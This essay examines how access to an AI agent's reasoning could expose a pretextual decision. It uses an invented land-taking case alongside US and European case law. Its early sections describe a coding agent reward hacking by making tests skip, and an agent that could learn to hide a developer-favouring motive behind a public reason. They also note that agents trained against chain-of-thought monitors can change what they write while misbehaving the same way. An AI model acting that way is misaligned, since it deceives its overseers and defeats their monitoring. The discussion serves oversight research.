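# Detecting pretext through access to an AI system's reasoning

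## Pretext and the record of an AI system's reasoning

A pretext is a stated reason that a decision-maker gives to conceal the operative reason, which is the one that actually produced the act. For example, an employer who dismisses a woman because she is pregnant might write "persistent lateness" on the form, and a police officer who wants to search a car might pull it over for a broken tail light. Each stated reason would be acceptable if it were the operative one. A stated reason can be a pretext even if it is true, so the employer's and the officer's reasons would still be pretexts if the woman had often been late and the light was broken.

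People seldom admit to a pretext, so courts have had to infer the operative reason from indirect evidence. AI systems appear to offer more direct evidence, because many write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and the companies that build them can also record the numbers their networks compute along the way. Someone who suspects an AI system of pretext can therefore ask for what looks like a record of its deliberation. Whether that record reveals the operative reason depends on what it contains, how it was produced and who can read it.

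### An invented case: land for flood drainage

In a hypothetical case, a redevelopment authority has the power of compulsory purchase (eminent domain in American law), which lets it take private land against the owner's will, with compensation, if the taking serves the public. It chooses sites using an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can search maps and registers, open files and write reports. The agent recommends taking one parcel "for flood drainage". The parcel's owner then learns that a private developer wants the land, and that the company supplying the agent trained it with a performance score that counts land assembled for that developer. She suspects that the agent picked her parcel to benefit the developer and gave drainage only as a publicly acceptable reason.

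Her suspicion could matter legally. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that New London, Connecticut, could take fifteen properties from nine owners for an economic development plan, although private companies would use much of the land. The majority added that a city may not take property "under the mere pretext of a public purpose" when its actual purpose is to benefit a private party. That rule posed little risk to New London because the state judges had all agreed that there was no evidence of an illegitimate purpose, and the city had not known who the private tenants would be when it adopted the plan. In the invented case, the beneficiary is known from the start because the score refers to it when counting land.

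Even so, an American court might decline to ask why the agent chose the parcel. Hellerman (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has never said whether judges should look at motive when the government takes land for a traditional public use. Drainage works would probably count as such a use. The owner can still ask the factual question of why the agent chose this parcel and not another, whatever a court would do with the answer.

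Much of what looks like pretext to her is something else, such as an honest mistake. Suppose the agent relied on an outdated flood map, which showed a channel that engineers had filled in decades earlier. The stated reason is then false, but the agent did act on it and concealed nothing. American courts draw this distinction in employment cases, where they ask whether the employer honestly believed the reason it gave, even if that reason was wrong.

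Or suppose the parcel would drain only a few streets and a better site lies next door. Drainage is then a weak reason for taking the parcel, and the owner can challenge the decision as a poor one, but drainage is not a pretext if it led the agent to choose the parcel. A weak reason is at most a clue to pretext, since a decision-maker hiding an embarrassing motive often has only a weak excuse to offer.

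Mixed motives are harder to classify. The agent may have given weight to both drainage and the developer's wishes but reported only drainage. Its stated reason then did influence the decision, but the explanation is incomplete. One way to sort such cases is to apply the but-for test and determine whether the agent would have made the same decision without the suspect reason. If it would have chosen the same parcel regardless of the developer's wishes, drainage was sufficient to justify the choice to the agent. If it would have chosen another site, the explanation omits the deciding factor.

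Justice Kennedy, who joined the *Kelo* majority but also wrote separately, stated a slightly different test. In a passage that Thomas quotes in a law journal article, he wrote that courts should strike down a taking when there is a clear showing that it is meant to favour a particular private party and its public benefits are only "incidental or pretextual". On that wording, a real drainage benefit would not save the purchase if it were a by-product of helping the developer.

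### The model behind the agent

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page of its developer documentation, puts the length of this reasoning at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. An agent built on such a model writes some reasoning, takes an action such as running a search or opening a file, and then continues reasoning with the result. The stored record of one run, including both reasoning and actions, is a trace. In the land case, the trace might begin with a list of riverside parcels, continue with queries to the flood records and the land register, and end with the recommendation.

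A chain of thought is text that the network outputs and then takes in again as material for the next step, not a transcript of what the network computes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, describes this text as often meaningfully correlated with a model's high-level reasoning, but not guaranteed to reflect the internal computation perfectly. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which a chain of thought reports the factors that produced the answer. An unfaithful chain of thought need not be a pretext, since a factor can go unreported without anything in the system working to hide it.

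Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights, to make whatever led to a high score more likely. In the simplest arrangement, the reward depends only on the outcome, such as whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests, and the reasoning is not graded. Training therefore strengthens any line of reasoning that tends to produce a rewarded outcome, whether or not the designers would have approved of it.

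What an AI system learns in training then depends on what the reward measures. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a coding agent that was given partly finished programs and told to make all the tests pass. In one run, the agent left the program unfinished and added a few lines that made the testing software skip every test. During training, it found two exploits that worked in nearly all of its practice tasks, and engineers had to intervene to fix each one. Earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured is called reward hacking.

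The invented land agent could arrive at its recommendation in the same way. The authority wants parcels that serve the public, but the agent's score is the number of parcels that reach the developer, perhaps because those are easy to count. The agent can therefore earn reward by favouring the developer's parcels, without doing the job it was built for. If human reviewers also reject any recommendation that mentions the developer, so that it scores nothing, training would favour recommendations that pick the developer's land and give an acceptable public reason. This could happen without any engineer intending it or anyone instructing the agent to deceive.

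A monitor is a person or, more usually, another model that reads a trace to detect misconduct. Developers use models because there is too much material for people to check; OpenAI gives the example of reviewing more than 10,000 lines of complex code by hand. OpenAI's monitor was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, given a simple prompt. It caught many more of the coding agent's hacks when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions. The reasoning was often explicit and included the phrase "Let's hack". *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports the same advantage in practical settings. It finds that the leading models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, meaning that a monitor can tell from the available record what they are doing, including whether they misbehave. A monitor reading the land agent's trace would look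 for a remark that the parcel raises the score and now needs a public justification.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each of its many layers computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Whatever led the agent to the parcel passed through the activations at some point, including anything that never reached the chain of thought, which makes them attractive as evidence. But their meaning isn't apparent from the numbers themselves. Interpretability is the study of methods for reading meaning from activations and weights. As of January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum judged that such methods could one day replace or surpass the monitoring of written reasoning but did not yet match it.

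### Four levels of access

The table lists four things an inspector looking into the land purchase might see, what each could contain, and who would usually hold it.

| Level of access | What it might contain in the land case | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Final explanation | "Recommended for flood drainage", with a page of supporting argument | The authority, and the owner once the authority gives its reasons |
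| Summary of the reasoning | A few sentences: the agent compared riverside parcels, checked flood records and settled on one | The authority, if its software requests summaries |
| Raw chain of thought | Every step as the model wrote it, with any remark about the developer or the score | The company that runs the model |
| Activations | The numbers computed at each step, which a specialist might search for signs that the developer's interest played a part | The company that runs the model |

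An outsider such as the landowner normally gets only the final explanation, which is what she distrusts. The authority, as a paying customer, can usually get a summary of the reasoning as well, but the large commercial providers do not release the raw reasoning. OpenAI's documentation states that the company does not expose raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, customers can switch on summaries of the model's "raw thoughts" but receive nothing fuller. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought of Claude models, and that the newer ones hide even the summary unless the customer asks for it.

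Each reply from Anthropic's system carries an encrypted copy of the model's full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back unchanged so that the model can continue from it. If the land agent ran on such a model, the authority's own files might contain the agent's entire reasoning in a form that the authority cannot read.

Anthropic and Google used to give users more access to their models' reasoning. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *Extended thinking*, said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning and that customers who needed the same for Claude 4 models could, in rare cases, contact the sales team. Google showed the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and then withdrew it. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported complaints from programmers who had relied on it to find out where the model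 went wrong; users on Google's forum called the change a "massive regression".

The main exception is open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how the company's open-weight models output their raw reasoning in a channel separate from the final answer, and notes that its hosted models do not offer this. An authority that ran its agent on an open-weight model could keep the raw chain of thought and, with suitable software, the activations.

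A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning when pretext is suspected. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, which may be enough for a programmer hunting a bug. But the landowner may be looking for a single line about the developer in thousands of words on drainage. Anthropic also uses one model to reason and another to summarise. If the summary doesn't mention the developer, she cannot tell whether the reasoning never did or the summarising model left it out as a detail.

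Anthropic cites misuse as a reason for withholding the raw text of its models' reasoning. OpenAI observed in 2025 that unrestricted reasoning may be unfit to show to users, and proposed having a separate model summarise or clean it so that developers would not have to train the reasoning itself to be presentable. The Frontier Model Forum similarly declines to recommend public disclosure, on the grounds that developers who had to publish raw reasoning would come under pressure to sanitise it. That argument has some force, but it leaves the landowner badly placed, because the record's value as evidence would then depend partly on people like her not reading it.

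A regulator or a court's expert could perhaps read the raw record in confidence, which would deal with the publicity. But a supplier that learns of incriminating reasoning will still want to train it away, and the model may then change what it writes without changing what it does, as OpenAI found when it penalised a coding agent for reasoning that set off the monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, describes written reasoning as a unique opportunity to watch for the intent to misbehave, but warns that this opportunity may be fragile. The landowner would need to know whether the full record would show why the agent chose her parcel, and whether it would still show this if the supplier had already trained the agent against a monitor that read the same record.

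## How courts infer a hidden purpose from outside

A judge who suspects pretext can usually see the decision, the events that led up to it, the stated reason, and how the same decision-maker treated other people. American courts have several ways of inferring the actual reason from such evidence, and the best known comes from employment law.

### Three steps in employment cases

The method goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist in St. Louis, worked for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas until it laid him off in 1964 during a general workforce cut. He protested that the company dismissed and hired people on racial grounds. In one protest, he and others stopped their cars on the main roads to the plant at the start of the morning shift, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. When Green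 applied for an advertised mechanic's job in 1965, the company rejected him, citing his part in the protests.

The Court set out three steps for such a dispute. The applicant first makes a prima facie case, which is enough evidence to require an answer from the employer. Green could do this by showing that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, that it rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications. These facts rule out the most common explanations for a rejection, such as the lack of a vacancy. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection. It need not prove that this was the operative reason, only produce evidence that would support it. The applicant can then try to show that the stated reason is a pretext. Later cases made clear that the applicant bears the burden of persuading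 the court that the employer discriminated, and that this burden never shifts to the employer.

The company's reason was true, which made Green's case difficult. He admitted blocking the road, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that an employer may refuse to rehire someone who has done that, but only if it applies the same standard to people of every race. Green's most useful evidence would therefore be that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious against it. The protest alone could not then explain why the company turned him away.

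The Court also pointed to the company's treatment of Green while he worked there, its reaction to his lawful civil rights activities and its general record on employing minorities. Statistics could help show that record, although the Court warned that a general pattern might not be enough to establish why an employer made a particular decision. It sent the case back for a new trial, which Green lost.

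### What a false explanation proves

Sometimes the employee can show that the stated reason is false. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether that is enough to win. Melvin Hicks, a black shift commander at a halfway house run by Missouri's prison service, had a satisfactory record until he got a new supervisor and a new superintendent in January 1984. Over the next few months his employer suspended, reprimanded, demoted and finally dismissed him.

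The trial judge did not believe the reasons the halfway house gave for dismissing Hicks. The house had disciplined no other supervisor for subordinates' violations, it had overlooked worse conduct by his colleagues, and his new boss had manufactured the quarrel that led to the dismissal. Hicks still lost, because the judge found that he had proved a crusade to get rid of him but not that the motive was race rather than personal dislike.

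The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the judge was entitled to rule that way. The statute prohibits discrimination, and a false explanation is not in itself discrimination. A court that disbelieves the employer may infer a racial motive but does not have to. The dissenting justices objected that employees would now have to disprove any innocent reason a judge might find in the record, including reasons the employer never gave.

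Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, added that an employer whose explanation fails has not necessarily lied. A company usually relies on one employee, often a fairly junior one, to report his own state of mind, and it may repeat that report in good faith. The redevelopment authority in the land case would similarly be repeating the agent's account of the choice and might sincerely believe it.

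Some lower courts took the reasoning in *Hicks* further and required separate proof of the forbidden motive. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000). Reeves was 57 and had worked for a manufacturer for 40 years when it dismissed him for keeping poor attendance records. He gave evidence that the time clock often failed to read employees' cards, and that supervisors then checked who was present and wrote in the start of the shift by hand. On the day of his dismissal, a director had blamed him for failing to report an employee's absence on two days when Reeves himself was in hospital.

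A jury found that the company had dismissed him because of his age. The appeals court overturned the verdict. It conceded that the jury could reasonably have disbelieved the company, but thought there was too little additional evidence that age was the motive. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision and gave two reasons why a false explanation can be evidence of discrimination. First, the law of evidence has long allowed a jury to treat a party's dishonesty about an important fact as a sign of guilt. Second, the employer is best placed to know why it acted, so if its stated reason is untrue, discrimination may well be the most likely explanation left.

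Even when an employee casts doubt on the employer's explanation, the employer still wins if the record conclusively reveals another lawful reason, or if the doubt is slight and there is plenty of independent evidence that no discrimination occurred. A false reason may also conceal something embarrassing but lawful, such as a manager's wish to give the job to a nephew. Besides discrediting his employer's explanation, Reeves testified that the same director, who was married to the company's president, had mocked his age by suggesting that he had arrived on the *Mayflower*.

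The Court's second reason does not fit the land case well. An employer that gives a false reason presumably knows the true one. A public authority that bought its AI agent from a supplier may know no more than the landowner about why the agent chose her parcel. If the drainage explanation is disproved, the authority may have been concealing the real reason, or may never have known it.

### Challenges to the test in 2025 and 2026

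The three steps still apply, but the Supreme Court has removed a requirement that some lower courts had added. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sued the Ohio Department of Youth Services for discrimination based on her sexual orientation. At the time, five federal appeals courts required members of a majority group to show "background circumstances", meaning additional evidence that their employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the statute contains no such requirement, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*.

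In *Ames*, the Court assumed without deciding that the three steps apply at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial (a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, *The Supreme Court Rejects A Heightened Summary Judgment Standard*). Many discrimination claims end at that stage. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, had already dissented when the Court declined to reconsider the method in *Ronald Hittle v. City of Stockton, California, et al* (2025). In *Ames* he explained that a plaintiff should need only a genuine dispute about the facts to reach trial, whereas the first step can require proof that the plaintiff's version is more likely than not true.

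A majority of the Court has shown no interest in reconsidering the method. The National Law Review's *Debate Over McDonnell Douglas Burden-Shifting Framework Continues* (2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 the Court turned away two more cases that challenged it. The Court had refused another earlier in the year. *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* (Elletson, 2026) reports a further refusal on 19 October. Some appeals judges object to the method. In August 2026 Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, called it "wrong", though his court considered itself bound to apply it.

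Some courts already let plaintiffs prove discrimination without a strict comparison to a colleague. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, asks whether all the circumstantial evidence together forms a "convincing mosaic" from which a jury could infer discrimination. The National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Reaffirms Holistic Review of Discrimination Claims at Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this worked for two black labourers who lost their jobs after refusing a drug test. A white colleague who refused the same test received a full day's pay and later got his job back, while the company paid the two black men only for the hours they had worked and would not reinstate them. The white man had a different job and longer service, which might have ruled him out under a strict comparison, but the court counted his treatment as evidence of discrimination along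 with everything else in the record.

### Circumstantial evidence against a public body

Courts have used a similarly broad approach to government decisions since *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A developer wanted to build racially integrated housing for people with low and moderate incomes in a mostly white suburb of Chicago. The village refused to rezone the land, which allowed only single-family houses. The Supreme Court ruled that the refusal would violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection only if a discriminatory purpose had been a motivating factor. A heavier effect on black people would not be enough.

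The Court listed the kinds of evidence that might reveal such a purpose but did not claim the list was complete. The table applies the list to the invented land purchase, where the suspected purpose is to benefit the developer. The last column gives facts that would count against the landowner's suspicion.

| Kind of evidence | What would support the suspicion | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
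| Effect of the decision | The agent's recommendations keep falling on land the developer wants, even where little flooding occurs | The developer wants riverside land, which any drainage scheme would also need |
| Historical background | The authority has passed land to this developer before, after buying it for other stated purposes | The area has flooded for years, and residents have asked for drainage works |
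| Sequence of events | Drainage first appears in the files a week after the developer asks about the parcel | Engineers proposed the site before the developer showed any interest |
| Departures from normal procedure | The authority skipped the engineering survey it normally commissions | The authority took the same steps as in its other purchases |
| Departures from normal criteria | The agent passed over a cheaper site that would drain more streets | The parcel ranks first on the criteria the authority normally uses |
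| Statements made at the time | Minutes or emails discuss the developer's plans for the parcel | The same papers discuss only water levels and cost |

The effect of a decision alone is rarely enough to prove a hidden purpose. The Court cited *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960) as an exception, because the effect in that case made the purpose clear. Alabama's legislature had redrawn Tuskegee's boundary from a square into a 28-sided figure, which removed all but four or five of the city's roughly 400 black voters and no white voters. Most cases are less extreme, so a judge has to combine several weaker clues. A skipped survey might mean only that the authority was short of money, but it is more suspicious if the authority skipped it a week after hearing from the developer.

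The developer in *Arlington Heights* lost. The village had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959, followed its usual procedures, and acted before on its stated concern for neighbouring property values and consistent zoning. The Court said that minutes, reports and statements made by the decision-makers at the time could be highly relevant. It expected officials to testify about their purposes only in extraordinary cases, and noted that legal privilege would often prevent testimony even then. An AI agent's trace would probably belong with the minutes and reports, since the agent writes it while making the recommendation rather than afterwards for a court.

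### When the government takes land

In *Kelo*, the Supreme Court warned about pretext but left lower courts to work out how a landowner could prove it. Justice Kennedy, whose vote the majority needed, gave the fullest guidance in his separate opinion. He wrote that a court facing a plausible accusation of favouritism should take it seriously and review the record, but should start by presuming that the government acted reasonably and for a public purpose.

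Kennedy then reviewed the evidence that had satisfied the trial judge in New London, including testimony from officials and company officers and the communications between them. The state had committed substantial public money before most of the private beneficiaries were known. The city had compared several development plans and chosen its developer from a group of applicants, without deciding on one beforehand. Kennedy also gave weight to the city's economic decline and the elaborate procedures it had followed. Nearly all of this is evidence of the *Arlington Heights* type. In the invented case, the landowner would have a weak argument about procedure if the authority followed its own rules, but a strong one about the choice of beneficiary, because the developer was known from the start.

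Since *Kelo*, some courts have been willing to look behind the stated purpose. In *Franco v. National Capital Revitalization Corp.* (2007), the District of Columbia's highest court let a shop owner argue that a plan to redevelop his shopping centre was a pretext for favouring a private developer. The city's council had declared that the project served the public, but the court held that the declaration did not automatically defeat his argument. It told the trial judge to focus on the benefits the public could expect from the project and to ask whether they were merely incidental to the developer's gain.

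The Pennsylvania Supreme Court was more demanding in *Middletown Township v. Lands of Stone* (2007). A township had taken a family's farm of about 175 acres, supposedly for recreation, a purpose state law allowed. The court required that purpose to be "real and fundamental" and looked for signs of a carefully developed plan. It found little evidence that the township had planned for recreation when it decided to take the farm, and concluded that the township mainly wanted to prevent development. The court therefore held the taking invalid, even though no private developer stood to benefit.

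The federal appeals court for New York has largely refused to inquire into hidden purposes. In *Goldstein v. Pataki* (2008), property owners claimed that officials had approved a Brooklyn project with a basketball arena, housing and public transport improvements to enrich its developer, Bruce Ratner. The court dismissed the claim before the owners could gather evidence from the other side. The owners had not denied that the project would bring several recognised public benefits, and the court did not read *Kelo* as requiring it to examine the private motives of every official who had supported the plan. It thought that doing so would be difficult in practice and would threaten the separation of powers.

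The same court went further in *Brinkmann v. Town of Southold* (2024). Two brothers had bought an empty lot on Long Island to build a hardware store. According to their complaint, the town tried to obstruct them, partly through a freeze on building permits, and then took the land for a park because it did not want the store. The court held, by two votes to one, that they had no claim even if all this was true. A park is a public use, and the court would not ask whether the town had chosen it in bad faith. The dissenting judge thought the Constitution should not allow a town to take land for a sham park. Three Supreme Court justices voted to hear the brothers' appeal, one short of the four needed.

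In New York, the landowner would probably lose at the outset if the drainage works were genuine, and she might never see the agent's reasoning. In Pennsylvania, a court would want to see the drainage plan. Even *Franco* and *Middletown Township* relied mainly on expected benefits and the quality of the planning, which a court can assess without direct evidence of what anyone was thinking. An AI agent could easily produce a long and well-argued plan after choosing the site for some other reason, so a court applying the Pennsylvania approach would need to know when the agent made the plan as well as how thorough it was.

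### When internal papers come to light

Courts occasionally see a decision-maker's internal papers. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Wilbur Ross, the Commerce Secretary, said he was acting on a Justice Department request for data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

But emails and other records showed that Ross had begun looking into the question soon after taking office, and they contained no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His staff looked for another part of the government that would ask for the data. They tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office before the Justice Department's civil rights staff became involved. They also helped supply the content of the request that Ross later cited. After making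 the request, the Justice Department declined to meet Census Bureau officials to discuss other ways of getting the same information.

By five votes to four, the Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived". It did not need to identify the real reason, and it did not do so. Federal agencies must explain their decisions so that courts and the public can assess them, and a made-up reason defeats that purpose. The Court therefore sent the decision back to the department, although it had also held that the law allowed Ross to add the question and that the evidence before him could have supported it. The government soon abandoned the question. A challenger who only has to show that the stated reason was contrived has an easier task than Hicks, who had to prove what the concealed motive was.

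The Court limited its ruling, observing that officials often have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones and that a court may not reject a decision on that ground alone. The census case was unusual because the explanation matched almost nothing in the record about how the decision was made.

The private notes in *Foster v. Chatman* (2016) were more explicit. Prosecutors in Georgia had rejected every eligible black candidate for the jury that sentenced Timothy Foster, a black man, to death in 1987. American lawyers can reject a certain number of candidates without giving a reason, but not because of their race. If the defence objects, the judge applies a three-step test much like the one in employment cases. The prosecutors gave several reasons unrelated to race, and the trial judge accepted them.

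Years later, Foster obtained the prosecution's file under the state's open-records law. Someone had highlighted the names of the black candidates in green on copies of the jury list, with a key in which green "represents Blacks". Other notes labelled individual candidates "B#1" and "B#2". A list of "definite NO's" began with the black candidates. One of them was Marilyn Garrett, though the lead prosecutor had told the trial judge that he decided to reject her only at the last minute.

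The Supreme Court ruled for Foster by seven votes to one, but it did not rely on the file alone. The state argued that the prosecutors had tracked race only to defend themselves against an accusation of discrimination, and nobody could say for certain who had written some of the notes. The Court also compared the candidates the prosecutors had rejected with those they had kept. The prosecutors had claimed that Garrett was unsuitable because she was divorced and, at 34, too young, yet they had accepted three of the four divorced white candidates and eight white candidates under 36. *McDonnell Douglas* recommends this kind of comparison, and Foster could have done much of it without the file. The notes added strong evidence that race had been on the prosecutors' minds from the beginning and that the lead prosecutor had misdescribed how he reached his decision.

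### Why courts stop short of examining minds

Internal records seldom reach a court in this way, partly because judges have limited the search for them. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the prices agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The trial court let the agents' lawyers question him at length about how he had studied the record and which subordinates he had consulted. The Supreme Court said this should never have happened, because the Secretary was deciding a dispute much as a judge would, and nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached his judgment.

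The rule protects the decision-maker's independence and officials' freedom to consult one another candidly. There seems to be little reason for a court to give software the same protection. The land authority could still argue that the agent's trace is part of its officials' deliberations, especially if they had asked the agent to compare options before they decided. American law gives such internal discussions some protection from disclosure because officials might otherwise hesitate to speak frankly.

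In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court reviewed the Secretary of Transportation's approval of a motorway through a park in Memphis. Congress had forbidden this unless there was no feasible and prudent alternative. The Secretary had issued no findings to explain his decision, and his lawyers defended it with statements officials had prepared for the lawsuit. The Court dismissed these as after-the-fact rationalisations and told the lower court to review the material the Secretary had before him when he made the decision.

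It then explained when a court may question officials about their thinking. If they made formal findings at the time, a challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. If they made none, questioning them may be the only effective way to review the decision. A challenger who suspects a pretext may be unable to get the best evidence of bad faith, because it may be in records that a court will not order the government to produce without evidence of bad faith. In the census case, the Supreme Court thought that the trial judge had ordered additional evidence too early. It let the order stand because the government had since added thousands of pages to the official record, and these gave enough cause for suspicion.

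In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court reasoned differently again. Plain-clothes officers in Washington watched a truck wait unusually long at a stop sign in an area known for drugs, then turn without signalling and drive off fast. They stopped it and saw bags of crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The defendants argued that the traffic offences were a pretext for a drug search, like the broken tail light in the officer's case at the start. The Court unanimously held that the officers' motive made no difference. If officers have good grounds to believe that a driver has broken a traffic law, the stop is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, whatever the officers hoped to find.

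The Court acknowledged that motives are hard to prove, but said this was not the main reason for its rule. An officer who admitted the pretext would still have made a lawful stop. The Court also did not want the legality of a stop to depend on police routines that vary from place to place. It added that a driver who believed the police had stopped him because of his race could bring an equal protection claim, where purpose does matter.

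Better access to a decision-maker's reasoning would therefore help in only some of these situations. It could supply the evidence that was missing in *Hicks*, where the trial judge had to choose between racial hostility and personal dislike. It would not help the defendants in *Whren* or the brothers in *Brinkmann*, because those courts had decided that the motive was legally irrelevant. Under *Morgan*, such access might not be available.

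### Purpose in Strasbourg and in bankruptcy

Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments from restricting rights for any purpose other than those the Convention allows. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights explained how to apply this rule when a government had both a permitted purpose and a hidden one. Ivane Merabishvili, a former prime minister of Georgia, was in custody awaiting trial on charges that included abuse of office. He said that guards had secretly taken him from his cell one night in December 2013 to meet the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about a former president's bank accounts and the death of an earlier prime minister.

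The Court held that a hidden purpose breaches Article 18 if it is the predominant one. Which purpose predominates depends on all the circumstances, including how reprehensible the hidden purpose is, and can change over time. The Court accepted that Georgia had arrested Merabishvili to investigate real suspicions, but found that by the time of the meeting, Georgia was keeping him in custody mainly to get information out of him. American mixed-motive rules often apply the but-for test instead.

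The judgment also made hidden purposes easier to prove. The Court had sometimes insisted on direct proof in earlier Article 18 cases, but it now said that its ordinary approach to evidence applied and that it could draw inferences from context and the sequence of events. It believed Merabishvili's account of the meeting over the government's denial, partly because the account was detailed and consistent and the official investigation had not followed obvious leads. The judges still disagreed about what the evidence proved, and found by only nine votes to eight that the government had breached Article 18.

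Bankruptcy law can avoid much of this difficulty. Johnson & Johnson faced tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer. In 2021 it reorganised its consumer business, moving the claims to a new company, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy within days. The filing halted the lawsuits, which claimants said was its real aim. They said a healthy corporate group was using bankruptcy to gain an advantage in litigation. American courts require a bankruptcy filing to be in good faith, which sounds like a question about motive.

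In January 2023, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a company files for bankruptcy in good faith only if the filing serves a valid bankruptcy purpose, and that LTL could have no such purpose unless it was in financial distress. It wasn't, because Johnson & Johnson had agreed to fund it up to the value of the old consumer business, which the court put at about $61.5 billion. The court therefore dismissed the case without having to decide what the executives had privately intended, since even a sincere wish to settle all the claims fairly would not have been enough.

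Under a similar rule for compulsory purchase, a court would decide whether the authority needed the parcel for drainage, without considering the agent's reasons. The landowner could then win against an honest authority that had picked a poor site, but she would lose if the agent had picked a good site to benefit the developer.

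## What counts as an AI system's real purpose

A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this point in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), and tests for pretext depend on it. McDonnell Douglas had a good reason to reject Percy Green's job application, because he had blocked the road to its plant. The question in his case was whether the company had acted on that reason or merely had it available.

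Davidson argued that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. Many philosophers of the time thought that a reason explains an action by making sense of it, not by causing it. Davidson replied that several reasons may make equally good sense of an action when the person acted on only one of them. If he is right, which reason the person acted on is a fact about how the decision came about.

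Causation is not quite enough, as Davidson himself later pointed out. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His wish caused him to let go, but it was not his reason for letting go. Something similar could happen in the land case if the developer's enquiries led officials to survey the parcel, and the agent recommended it because the survey produced better flood data than was available for any other site. The agent would have picked another site if the developer had not been interested, but it gave that interest no weight.

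### Three standards for mixed motives

Courts need a rule for decisions made for both acceptable and unacceptable reasons. In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board had declined to renew a teacher's contract. The board cited his obscene gestures at pupils and his call to a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress. Only the call was protected speech. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the teacher had to show that his speech was a motivating factor, but that the board could still win by proving it would have made the same decision without it. This is the but-for test with the burden of proof on the decision-maker. Without this defense, a teacher with a poor record could make his job safer by saying something controversial.

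*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a state law that ranked military veterans above everyone else for civil service jobs. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators could foresee that the law would keep women out of many posts. The Supreme Court upheld the law, explaining that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

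Other courts look for the predominant purpose, as the Strasbourg judges did in *Merabishvili*.

A hypothetical example shows how the three standards differ. Suppose the land agent gives each parcel points for drainage and points for the developer's gain, then recommends the parcel with the highest total. The only alternative to the landowner's parcel is the one next door, which gets 8 points for drainage and 0 for the developer's gain.

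| Points for the landowner's parcel | But-for test | "Because of" test | Predominant purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drainage 6, developer 5 | Fails: without the developer's points, the parcel next door wins 8 to 6 | Fails: the developer's gain counted in the parcel's favour | Arguable |
| Drainage 9, developer 5 | Passes: the parcel still wins 9 to 8 | Fails | Passes: drainage |
| Drainage 9, developer 0, although the agent predicts the developer's gain | Passes | Passes: the gain is a side effect | Passes: drainage |

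In the top row, a court could call either factor predominant, because drainage supplied more than half the points but the developer's points decided between the two parcels. In the middle row, the authority would have a complete defence under *Mt. Healthy*, even though its explanation left out a factor the agent had counted.

A real agent built on a language model has no such score sheet. Before a court can apply any of these standards to it, someone has to define what it means for the agent to act because of the developer.

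### Intention as a calculation

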